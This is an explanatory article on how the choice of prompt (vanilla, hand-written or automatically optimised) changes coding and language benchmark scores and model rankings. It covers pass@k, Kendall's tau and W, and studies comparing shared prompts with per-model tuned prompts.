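# Ranking language models on coding benchmarks under vanilla, hand-written and automatically optimised prompts

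## What a coding benchmark score depends on

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic check on the answers. Developers of large language models publish scores on such benchmarks, and people choosing a model read the scores as a ranking. But a score depends on the model, the text that presents each problem to it (the prompt), and the software that extracts the code from the reply and runs it. If two models change places when only the prompt has changed, the cause may be the models themselves or the way the software handled their replies.

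### From problem to score

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that many later prompt experiments use. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the code-sharing site GitHub, which holds solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), an English description (the docstring), and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are not included in the prompt. A unit test runs the function on a known input and compares the result with the right answer.

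The sample problem in Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a current version of the benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is `has_close_elements`. The function receives a list of numbers and a threshold, and must return True if any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. The docstring gives two examples. For the list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, the answer is False. For `[1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0]` and a threshold of 0.3, it is True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart.

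To give this problem to a model, the evaluator needs a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots that each problem fills. The evaluator fills the template, sends the prompt to the model, cleans up the reply, runs the code against the tests and computes the metric (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*).

Prompt templates differ even for the same 164 HumanEval problems. Chen and colleagues gave no instruction. Their prompt contained a header, the function signature and the docstring, and the model continued the text. Inspect Evals starts with a short instruction to implement the whole function and reply only with its code. In *Eval*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each problem follows a request for a self-contained script inside a markdown code block.

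Chat models also take their input in separate parts. The system prompt holds instructions for the whole conversation, and the user prompt holds the request. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) used both when they ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on HumanEval. Their system prompt was the single sentence "You are a Python programming expert." In the user prompt, they asked for the function and its imports, without comments or other text, and then gave the problem.

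The evaluator has to extract a program from the model's reply. GPT-4o sometimes wrapped its code in markdown code block markers, so Thureck and colleagues removed them. When a reply contained several solutions, they used the first. Chen and colleagues' model would keep writing past the end of the function, so they stopped it as soon as it began a new line with one of five strings, including `def`, `class` and `#`.

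Rules like these can cause a correct answer to fail. The 2021 rule drops any helper function that a model places after the main one, and the program then fails. Under a rule that takes the first solution, a model that writes a rough draft before its final version is scored on the draft. Both problems have little to do with programming skill and depend on the prompt, since asking for explanations or drafts produces replies that simple extraction rules mishandle.

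The program then runs against the tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps faulty or malicious code from doing damage, and it counts as correct only if it passes every test. Suppose the model's version of `has_close_elements` compares only neighbouring numbers. It gets both docstring examples right, because 2.8 and 3.0 are next to each other, but it fails on the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 with a threshold of 0.3. The benchmark detects the mistake only if its tests include a case like that. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with 80 times more tests and corrected reference solutions. Almost every score was lower on HumanEval+, by up to 19.3% for single attempts.

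### pass@1 and pass@k

A model usually gives a different reply each time because it picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The evaluator therefore estimates a chance of success. The pass@1 score is the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, averaged over the problems, and pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k samples does.

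The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs and look whether any of them passed, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result can vary a lot from run to run. They draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain only failures. If two of five programs for `has_close_elements` pass, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. Of the ten possible pairs of programs, three contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased.

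The score depends heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety among the samples helps when only one has to succeed. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, while Inspect Evals draws five by default. When comparing two published scores, it helps to check these settings before looking at the prompts.

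### Vanilla, hand-written and optimised prompts

A vanilla prompt is the benchmark's own task text with little or no added instruction. Here is an invented one, in which `{problem}` marks the slot for the signature and docstring of `has_close_elements`:

```
Complete this Python function.

{problem}
```

In a hand-written prompt, a person has added instructions, structure, a role or examples in order to raise the score. This one is also invented:

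```
You are a senior Python developer who writes careful code.
List the edge cases first, such as an empty list.
Then explain your method step by step.
Finish with the complete function in one code block.
```

Solved example: {another problem and its solution}

Now solve: {problem}
```

The solved example makes this a few-shot prompt; without any examples it would be zero-shot. The third line requests chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The example lengthens the prompt, and the reasoning lengthens the reply. A longer reply creates more opportunities for extraction errors.

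An optimised prompt comes from a program that proposes variants, scores them on sample tasks and keeps the best. An invented result of such a search:

A coding prompt can include instructions to make every example in the docstring hold, compare all pairs rather than only neighbours unless the docstring limits the search, treat "closer than" as strict, keep the signature, and return only code.

{problem}
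```

A search might keep the rule about neighbours because it fixed a few failures on the sample tasks, but the rule could be useless or harmful on other problems. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) describes the hope behind the method, which is that if small changes in wording can lead a model to write wrong code, other small changes may lead it towards a correct solution.

Experiments do not always fit these labels. Thureck and colleagues call their baseline "vanilla" although their system prompt gives the model a role. They also found errors in the original HumanEval text, including spelling mistakes and two problems whose examples use a different signature from the one in the task. When they had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite every docstring for clarity, GPT-4o's average pass rate was 0.748, compared with 0.886 for the original text. Mistral-7B made each rewrite without any check on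 whether it helped, so these were not optimised prompts in the sense above. The result suggests that rewriting prompts without scoring them can lower pass rates, but it provides little evidence about optimisers.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does, short of retraining, to get the best performance from a model. Besides better prompts, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists giving the model tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several replies, and using scaffolds (software that guides a model through repeated steps). According to the Institute, research has found that such techniques improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

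The Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, so it worries mainly about underestimating them, because a skilled user might draw out an ability that a careless test missed. Ordinary comparisons have the same problem. If a model fails `has_close_elements` five times out of five, it scores zero whether it is unable to write the function or the prompt caused the failure. Reading the failed replies is often the quickest way to find out which. A high score is easier to interpret, provided the tests are strict and the solutions were not in the model's training data.

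Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's capability that doesn't report how the capability was elicited is a claim about one testing configuration. Their audit of academic papers suggests that readers often cannot reconstruct that configuration. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

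### Model–prompt interaction and Kendall's tau

A change of prompt can alter a ranking when it helps some models more than others, or helps some and harms others. This is called model–prompt interaction. Without it, poor elicitation does not distort the ranking. If a better prompt added five points to every model, for example, the order would stay the same.

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 77% under a vanilla prompt, and a hand-written prompt raises A to 82% and B to 84%. Both models improve, but B now leads, which is a rank reversal. If B had risen only to 80%, it would have gained more than A (three points against two) but still trailed. B overtakes A only if its gain exceeds A's by more than the original gap, so a smaller difference in gains can reverse the ranking of closely matched models.

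In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked two models of the same family to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

With more than two models, it helps to have a number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With P pairs in agreement, Q in disagreement and no ties,

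$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Suppose four models rank ABCD under one prompt and ACBD under another. Five of the six pairs of models keep their order and one, B and C, reverses, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and fully reversed ones give −1. Mizrahi and colleagues use a variant that adjusts the denominator for ties.

Tau falls by the same amount whether two models that swap places are a tenth of a point apart or twenty points apart, and whether they are at the top of the table or the bottom. Someone who only wants to know which model is best therefore can't tell from a tau of 0.67 whether the top model has changed.

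### What work on language tasks found in 2023 and 2024

Concern that prompts affect model rankings began with language tasks such as classification and word puzzles. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capitals and option numbering in prompts. Accuracy varied by up to 76 points on a single task, though the median spread was 7.5. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 0.14 probability that the other led by at least two points under a different format. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. Mizrahi and colleagues then paraphrased the instructions for 20 models and 39 tasks. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, they found two paraphrases that produced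 negatively correlated model rankings (tau below zero). Because that result comes from the worst pair among roughly 200 paraphrases per task, it shows that such disagreement is possible but is a poor guide to the usual effect of paraphrasing.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, later attributed part of this to scoring. They compared rigid scoring methods with a second language model that judged whether an answer was right in substance. With the judge model, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates (Spearman's, which also runs from −1 to 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the models' rankings still varied considerably between templates.

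It was unclear how much of this would carry over to code. *ReCode* (2022) altered docstrings and function names in HumanEval to test how well models handle changed input, but in 2025 Pan and colleagues still described prompt sensitivity in code benchmarks as unexplored. They point out that code prompts are longer and more structured, and that many code benchmarks run the answer, whereas language benchmarks compare strings. Very different programs can pass the same tests, which removes much of the rigidity that Hua and colleagues blamed. The remaining rigidity is in extracting the program from the model's response, where a stray line of text can make a correct program fail.

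## Choosing between one shared prompt and the best prompt for each model

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt, but a company choosing a model for a product would more likely adapt the prompt to each candidate before comparing the results. The two procedures can put different models in first place even when both are done correctly, because they measure different things.

### Four scores from the same results

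An evaluator who runs every model under every prompt in some set gets a score s(m, p) for each model m and prompt p. The evaluator could then report any of four numbers for each model.

| Quantity | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score under one shared prompt | s(m, p) for a single p, the same for all models | Which model does better when only the model changes? |
| Mean score | Average of s(m, p) over the prompts | Which model does better in typical use, with prompts of many kinds? |
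| Best score | Largest s(m, p) | Which model does better after tuning, and how much can it do at most? |
| Worst score | Smallest s(m, p) | Which model holds up best under a prompt that suits it badly? |

A shared prompt gives a controlled comparison. If the prompt text, settings and extraction rule are the same, a difference in scores comes from the models. But the difference is measured only under that prompt, which may suit one model better than the others.

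The mean score across prompts describes typical use if the prompts resemble the ones people write. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who publish scores for a new model, because a single lucky or unlucky wording has little effect on it. For someone who will use a model with one fixed prompt in one application, they recommend the best score. Prompts on which the model does badly don't matter in that case, since the developer won't use them. They also advise checking the winning prompt on fresh samples. The best of many prompts usually gets part of its score from luck on the problems used to select it.

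The best score is only a rough estimate of the upper bound on a model's capability, though people also read it as the bound itself. A search tries a small share of the possible prompts, so an untried prompt might score higher. On the other hand, picking the highest score favours prompts that did well partly by luck, which pushes the estimate up.

The worst score matters for reliability, for example in a coding assistant whose users phrase their requests in many ways. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared prompts with the same meaning and found that the worst one is almost impossible to predict without knowing which model will receive it. An evaluator therefore can't measure the worst score by giving every model the same deliberately awkward prompt.

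A model's best score across prompts can be far above its mean score. On a task that asked for rhyming words, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place by best score, at 0.74, but had mean scores of 0.17 and 0.15. A team with time to tune the prompt could have used either model, but a person typing their own instruction would mostly have got wrong answers.

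### An invented example with three winners

Suppose three models have the following scores, in per cent, under a vanilla, a hand-written and an optimised prompt.

| Model | Vanilla | Hand-written | Optimised | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **70** | 68 | 71 | 69.7 | 71 | **68** |
| B | 66 | **75** | 69 | **70.0** | 75 | 66 |
| C | 64 | 66 | **76** | 68.7 | **76** | 64 |

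A scores highest under the vanilla prompt. Across the three prompt types, A has the highest minimum score, B has the highest mean, and C has the highest maximum. Ranking by vanilla results alone would put C last, six points behind A. A company that plans to run an optimiser should prefer C, if the result holds on new problems. A company that has written its own prompt and won't change it should look only at the hand-written results, where B leads by seven points.

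B's lead on the mean is a third of a point, and it depends on which prompts are in the set. If the evaluator adds a second vanilla prompt and each model gets the same score on it as on the first, the means become 69.75 for A, 69.0 for B and 67.5 for C, and A leads. An evaluator who reports a mean over prompts therefore needs to give a reason for the choice of prompts, for example that they are a sample of what users type.

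Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for platforms on which users see and change the prompt. It multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between best and mean:

$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{mean})\bigr)$$

With scores written as fractions, B gets 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.713, C gets 0.704 and A gets 0.701. C has a higher maximum than B, but its combined score is lower because its average falls further below that maximum. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian-language benchmark, adopted the maximum, the average and this combined score for its results.

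Real models have produced a similar pattern. HELM, a Stanford University framework for running many models on many benchmarks, gives every model the same prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, also tested three ways of posing multiple-choice questions. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, Meta's OPT (175B) scored 58.6%, 44.6% and 30.9% under the three methods, and an early Anthropic model scored 55.8%, 44.4% and 69.6%. OPT was slightly ahead under the first two methods and almost 40 points behind under the third, which lists all the answer choices in one prompt. When each model used its best method, the Anthropic model led by 11 points. The paper concluded that it was unclear in what sense using the same method for every model is fair.

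### How far rankings move when every model gets its best prompt

*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by connecting HELM to DSPy, a programming framework that builds prompts from parts and can optimise them automatically. The first version, from November 2025, covers four models, and a later revision covers six.

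They used five prompting methods:

- HELM's usual prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in DSPy's layout, which names the input and output fields.
- That layout with a request for chain-of-thought.
- An optimiser that selects solved examples to put in the prompt.
- MIPROv2, an optimiser that selects examples and also rewrites the instruction.

The seven benchmarks cover general reasoning, graduate-level science, school mathematics and four medical tasks. None is a coding benchmark, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

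The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. In the first version, with four models, it had changed on three. Part of that increase is to be expected, because six models form 15 pairs and four models form only six, so there are more close pairs that could swap. The three swaps in the first version were:

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's usual prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
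| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculation) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, both leads are within the roughly three-point margin that Aali and colleagues give for each score. The other two rows are more informative. GPT-4o gained almost ten points on GSM8K, while Gemini gained almost nothing. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude made up a 13-point deficit. Its final lead of 0.6 points means little, but in the original table it looked much weaker than the other model.

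Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the four models in the first version ranked in the same order under all five methods: o3 Mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o. The gap between o3 Mini and Claude shrank from 6.1 points under HELM's usual prompt to 3.4 when each used its best prompt. So the choice of prompt could change which model looks best for medical calculation, but not which of the four is best overall.

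Most of the improvement came from chain-of-thought. Average accuracy in the revised version rose from 61.4% under the baseline prompt to 66.2% with chain-of-thought and 66.3% with the optimisers. The optimisers' prompts could be elaborate, such as one from MIPROv2 that placed the model in a busy emergency room, with an attending physician waiting for a risk score and a patient whose life might depend on the answer.

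A controlled test on MedCalc-Bench supports the same conclusion. Aali and colleagues kept the prompts' instructions and examples the same and switched only the reasoning on or off. Reasoning raised the average score of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, from 8.7% to 21.7%, and that of GPT-4o from 19.9% to 26.8%. Scores also varied less from prompt to prompt with reasoning. The standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 1.0 points for Qwen3 4B and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o.

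Much of the reordering occurs because a request for reasoning helps a model that would otherwise answer at once but does little for one that reasons anyway. In the first version, the three models without built-in reasoning gained about five points on average between HELM's prompt and their best one. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which has built-in reasoning, gained 2.3 points and did slightly better without the request. If all the models in a comparison reason by default, as many current ones do, this source of rank reversals should mostly disappear.

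Each model's "best prompt" score is the highest of five results on the test questions, so luck inflates it a little, even though the optimisers never saw those questions. Aali and colleagues also ran each optimiser only once per case, and another run might have found a better or worse prompt.

### The argument for tuning each model first

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that anyone choosing a model for an application should optimise the prompt for each candidate before scoring it. The researchers, from the software company SAP and Stanford, presented the paper in the industry track of ACL 2025, a large language technology conference. They distinguish model-centric evaluation, which treats the model as an interface that should cope with any reasonable prompt, from application-centric evaluation, which looks for the combination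 of model and prompt that does the job best. A fixed prompt makes sense for the first aim, but a test that uses one for the second omits the prompt that would be deployed with the model.

They tested five models from 2024, labelled A to E for confidentiality (unrelated to the invented models above). Three datasets were public: GSM8K, OpenBookQA and five subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The other five came from SAP's own work and included answering questions about product documentation and extracting data from delivery notes. They ran two optimisers: TextGrad, which rewrote the instructions for all eight datasets, and MIPRO, which also chose examples but was used only on the public datasets. GPT-4o supplied the feedback for both.

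Kendall's tau between the default and optimised rankings averaged 0.23 with TextGrad and 0.36 with MIPRO. For five models without ties, a tau of 0.2 means four of the ten pairs changed order. Tau varied widely between tasks. With TextGrad, it was 0.95 for routing requests to the right part of a digital assistant, where no score moved by more than two points. It was −0.40 for a dataset of consultancy questions, where Model C fell from first place to last and Model E rose from fourth to first.

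Some of these figures are weaker evidence than others. On OpenBookQA, tau was −0.11, but four of the five models scored between 95% and 97.4% before optimisation, so a change of a point or two could reorder them. The consultancy test had only 74 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The appendix repeats the GSM8K scores under MMLU, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check the MMLU result.

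Text-to-SQL is the dataset closest to programming, although the models had to produce a structured description of a database query, and the metric compared the description's fields with a reference. Model E rose from 62.5% to 72.6% and took first place from Model C. But the dataset has only 56 examples, and Sadjoli and colleagues tested on all of them, including those the optimiser had used, so the result can't show how well the prompt would work on new requests.

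The examples in the appendix also leave it unclear what the optimiser improved. The GSM8K metric took the last number in a reply as the answer. In one example, Model D correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees left, but its final sentence said he had 91 trees left after 10 years, so the metric took 10 as the answer and marked the reply wrong. TextGrad's new prompt told the model to highlight its final answer at the end, and the next reply passed. On Text-to-SQL, Model E got no credit for one example because it had added explanations around the structured output.

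Model D, the smallest of the five at 8 billion parameters, rose from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K and from a tie for third place to first. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the formatting fix. But Model D also scored 92.0% without optimisation, using examples that HELM had picked at random. Model A's score on OpenBookQA rose from 66.4% to 96.8% after TextGrad, and it reached 97.4% with random examples alone.

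This weakens the case for tuning each model separately. A shared prompt with a few examples and a clear answer format would have produced most of those two gains, and Models C and E were slightly ahead of D in GSM8K's default ranking with random examples. Hua and colleagues found the same problem with rigid scoring. The formatting failures still matter in applications, since a program that requires structured data can't use a reply wrapped in explanation. But the fix is simple, and an evaluator can apply it to every model at once.

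Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and tested no reasoning models, so the results may be different today. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the prompt for each model changed the ranking of current models on chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark.

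### The case for one shared prompt

HELM's developers used the same prompts throughout because they regard prompts as user behaviour. Most people won't run an optimiser before asking a question, and someone who switches models wants the old prompts to keep working. If a model needs special wording to perform well, that is a weakness, and a shared prompt exposes it. In one of HELM's own checks, a prompt that gave the Anthropic model 67.3% on a question-answering task lowered the score of BLOOM, an open model, from around 60% to 8.5%, a drop that a per-model best score would hide.

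A shared prompt is also cheaper. With five samples for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, each model must generate 820 programs for one prompt and 32,800 for 40 prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues left commercial models out of their main experiment partly because running everything on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

Researchers can estimate a mean or best score without running every paraphrase on every problem. To estimate a mean, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each problem a randomly chosen paraphrase, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. To estimate a best score, they tried all the paraphrases on ten problems, kept the best 100 for ten more, and ran only the top ten on the rest. Optimisation can also be cheap. The most expensive run in Aali and colleagues' study cost less than $10.

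The larger cost may come from using the prompts afterwards. The chain-of-thought prompt added 164 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) to each question, while the two optimisers' prompts added 1,741 and 1,816 on average because they contained examples. Few companies would want to pay for the extra tokens on every request for an average gain of 0.1 points over chain-of-thought.

Reproducibility is another argument for fixing the prompt format. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, specifies the exact format so that other people can obtain the same scores. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran five models on ARC-Challenge in two common formats. In the first, the model scores each answer as a continuation of the question, and in the second, the prompt lists all the options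 with letters. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in the first format and by 29.6 in the second. Biderman and colleagues found no mention of the format in the models' technical reports, so they had to infer from the published scores that both developers had used the second.

A paper that reports best scores should include the final prompt for every model as well as a description of the method. An optimised prompt is just text, so others can run a published one as easily as a vanilla prompt. The search that produced it is harder to reproduce because it depends on random choices and on the model that proposed the variants.

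### When one model gets more tuning than its rivals

The most serious objection to per-model prompts is that the effort put into each model's prompt is rarely equal. Developers know their own model best and have an incentive to make it look good. In the invented example, each developer could publish a table of correct scores that ranks its own model first, by using the best prompt for that model and the vanilla prompt for the other two. A would win with 71 against B's 66 and C's 64, B would win with 75 against A's 70 and C's 64, and C would win with 76 against A's 70 and B's 66.

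In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested how prompt choice affects the ranking of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They took six small models and 11 tasks from MTEB, a public leaderboard that lets contributors set the prompts for their own models. For each task, they had other models write roughly 40 suitable prompts. They then gave one model its best prompt for every task, left the others on their default prompts, and recalculated the ranking.

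According to the main text, this moved bge-large from fifth place to third. In the appendix, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recalculated the rankings 1,000 times with random resamples of the tasks and prompts, and bge-large's average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90. The two smaller models in its family gained more, from 5.35 to 4.38 and from 5.58 to 4.24. Unequal tuning thus raised models in the lower half of the table by about one place, but the two leading models stayed on top whichever rival was tuned.

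Some of that gain was arguably deserved. The default prompt for all three bge models was "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of tweets. Replacing it corrected an unsuitable prompt but also gave the model an advantage that its rivals did not have. Someone who sees only the new score can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

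Kostiuk and Enevoldsen claim that any of the six models can reach first place, but this holds only when its rivals get their worst prompts. They present this as a limit on what manipulation could achieve, not as a description of real submissions. They also point out that developers can select favourable prompts without intending to manipulate the ranking, simply by trying several during development and reporting the one that worked best. For most of the models, the published scores were above the median of the scores that the new prompts produced.

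Aali and colleagues report that Qwen3 4B, with an optimised prompt, scored slightly above the 78.4% that HELM's public leaderboard listed for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. They use this result to show how much a model's apparent standing depends on its prompt. It is not evidence that Qwen3 4B is better, because DeepSeek-R1 did not get an optimised prompt.

### Giving every model the same chance

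One compromise is to keep a shared prompt but choose it more carefully. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent comparison of Google's Gemini with other models, gave every model the same prompts. Its researchers consulted the Gemini team and adopted some of the team's recommended prompts, but only where they worked better for every model. This rule removes prompts that are worse for all the models, but it can't settle the disputed case, in which a prompt raises one model's score and lowers another's.

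The alternative is to optimise a prompt for each model, using the same optimiser, sample tasks and number of attempts. The evaluator then scores the winning prompts on problems that were not used in the search. Aali and colleagues suggest that leaderboards report results under several prompts, and they warn that optimisation could encourage gaming unless evaluators also report how much searching they did. Equal budgets don't make the comparison perfectly neutral. For example, prompts proposed by GPT-4o may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.

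Whether it is worth finding the best prompt for each model depends on how far apart the models' scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

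These were not coding tasks, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark. If one candidate leads by 20 points under a sensible shared prompt with a clear output format, tuning is unlikely to change the decision. If the lead is two points and the company will tune its prompt anyway, it should tune both candidates equally and compare them on fresh problems. A public leaderboard serves many applications, so it would be more useful if it listed both the shared-prompt score and the best score. In the invented example, readers need both of model C's scores, 64 and 76, to see that the model is good but needs the right prompt.

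## Testing whether rewording the prompt changes the order of models

A ranking based on a shared prompt is sound only if other sensible wordings would produce much the same ranking. To check this, an evaluator can reword the template many times without changing its meaning, run every model on every version, and compare the rankings. In 2025, Pan and colleagues did this with ten open-weight models on eight coding tasks, using 100 versions of each template.

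Pan and colleagues took two of the eight tasks from CRUXEval, in which a model reads a short Python function and predicts the output for a given input, or finds an input that produces a given output. Four came from TestEval, in which the model writes tests for a program. The other two came from CoderUJB, a Java benchmark, and involved deciding whether a function has a defect and writing a test from a bug report. None of the eight is the usual task of writing a function from a description. Pan and colleagues left out HumanEval because its prompt is so simple that there is little to vary. The models had 6.7 to 34 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards.

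### Making 100 versions of a template

A language model that freely rewrites a whole prompt may accidentally change the task. To limit this risk, Pan and colleagues first split each template by hand into a tree with four kinds of part: text (instructions and code), tags (section names such as `ANS`), formats (the brackets or symbols around a tag) and delimiters (the line breaks or symbols between sections). They allowed five edits: paraphrasing text, paraphrasing a tag, changing a tag's capitals, changing a format and changing a delimiter. No edit could add or remove a part, so every version kept the original structure.

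A program then produced the versions in a loop:

1. It picks a template at random from a pool, which at first holds only the original, and picks one of the edits that the template allows.
2. GPT-4o supplies the new wording or symbol.
3. Hand-written rules look for contradictions. If the tag `[ANS]` has become `[RESULT]`, for example, an instruction to answer inside `[ANS]` tags is now wrong, and GPT-4o corrects it.
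4. The program rejects edits that don't follow the instructions. For texts of more than ten words, it also rejects a paraphrase if a numerical measure of similarity in meaning falls below 0.85.
5. A template that passes goes into the pool, where later rounds can edit it again.

The loop stopped at 100 templates, including the original. The versions averaged about four or five edits. Pan and colleagues read the paraphrases and judged that all of them kept the original meaning.

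### How far the scores moved

For each of the 80 combinations of model and task, Pan and colleagues measured how far the original template's score lay from the average over all 100 templates. In 24% of the combinations, the distance was more than one standard deviation, which they count as substantial. But about 32% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie that far from the mean, so 24% is no more than one would expect if the original were just another template from the same pool. The measure also does not account for how large the standard deviation is.

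Their other measure is the relative gain from the best template over the original, so a rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of 10%. The gain exceeded 10% in 39% of the combinations. About two thirds of these cases involve defect detection, Mistral-7B or CodeGemma-7B. On TestEval's general test-writing task, CodeGemma-7B could gain 166% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only 1%. The highest of 100 scores is also partly due to luck, especially since six of the eight tasks used only 100 problems.

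Some very small edits had large effects:

| Edit | Task | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Program under test:" put in capitals | Write tests | Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| | | CodeGemma-7B | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| "Your test method should begin with:" became "Initiate your test method with:" | Write tests for one path through a program | CodeLlama-13B | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
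| Answer options A and B became Alpha and Beta | Detect defects | Llama3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| | | CodeGemma-7B | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The last two edits each reversed the order of the two models. CodeLlama-13B went from 28 points ahead of Mistral-7B to 9 behind because of a phrase that users would consider unimportant. Pan and colleagues picked these cases because the changes were large, so they aren't evidence of what rewording usually does.

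### Kendall's W and the order of the models

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. To measure agreement among 100 of them, Pan and colleagues used a related number, Kendall's W. It adds up the ranks that each model receives and checks how far apart the totals are. If the templates agree, the best model collects a very low total and the worst a very high one. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. With m templates and n models,

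$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the totals are all equal.

Suppose two templates rank three models ABC and a third ranks them ACB. Model A's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, B's to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and C's to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The average total is 6, and the squared differences from it add up to S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, so W = (12 × 14)/(9 × 24) ≈ 0.78.

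The results for the real models were:

| Task | All ten models | Three CodeLlama models | Two Llama 3 models | Two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an input | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Predict an output | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write tests | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Write tests for one line | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Write tests for one branch | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
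| Write tests for one path | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Detect defects | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Write a test from a bug report | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Across all ten models, rewording the template changed the order only a little on seven of the eight tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that the gaps between models of different designs and generations were too large for rewording to close.

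Agreement was often much lower within a family. For two models, W equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of templates under which a given model leads. The value of 0.06 for the two Llama 3 models therefore means that one led under about 62 templates and the other under about 38. Testing them with a single template would have given a clear ranking, but a different wording had a good chance of reversing it. The three CodeLlama models differ mainly in size, and Pan and colleagues expected the larger ones to win consistently, but on three tasks they often did not.

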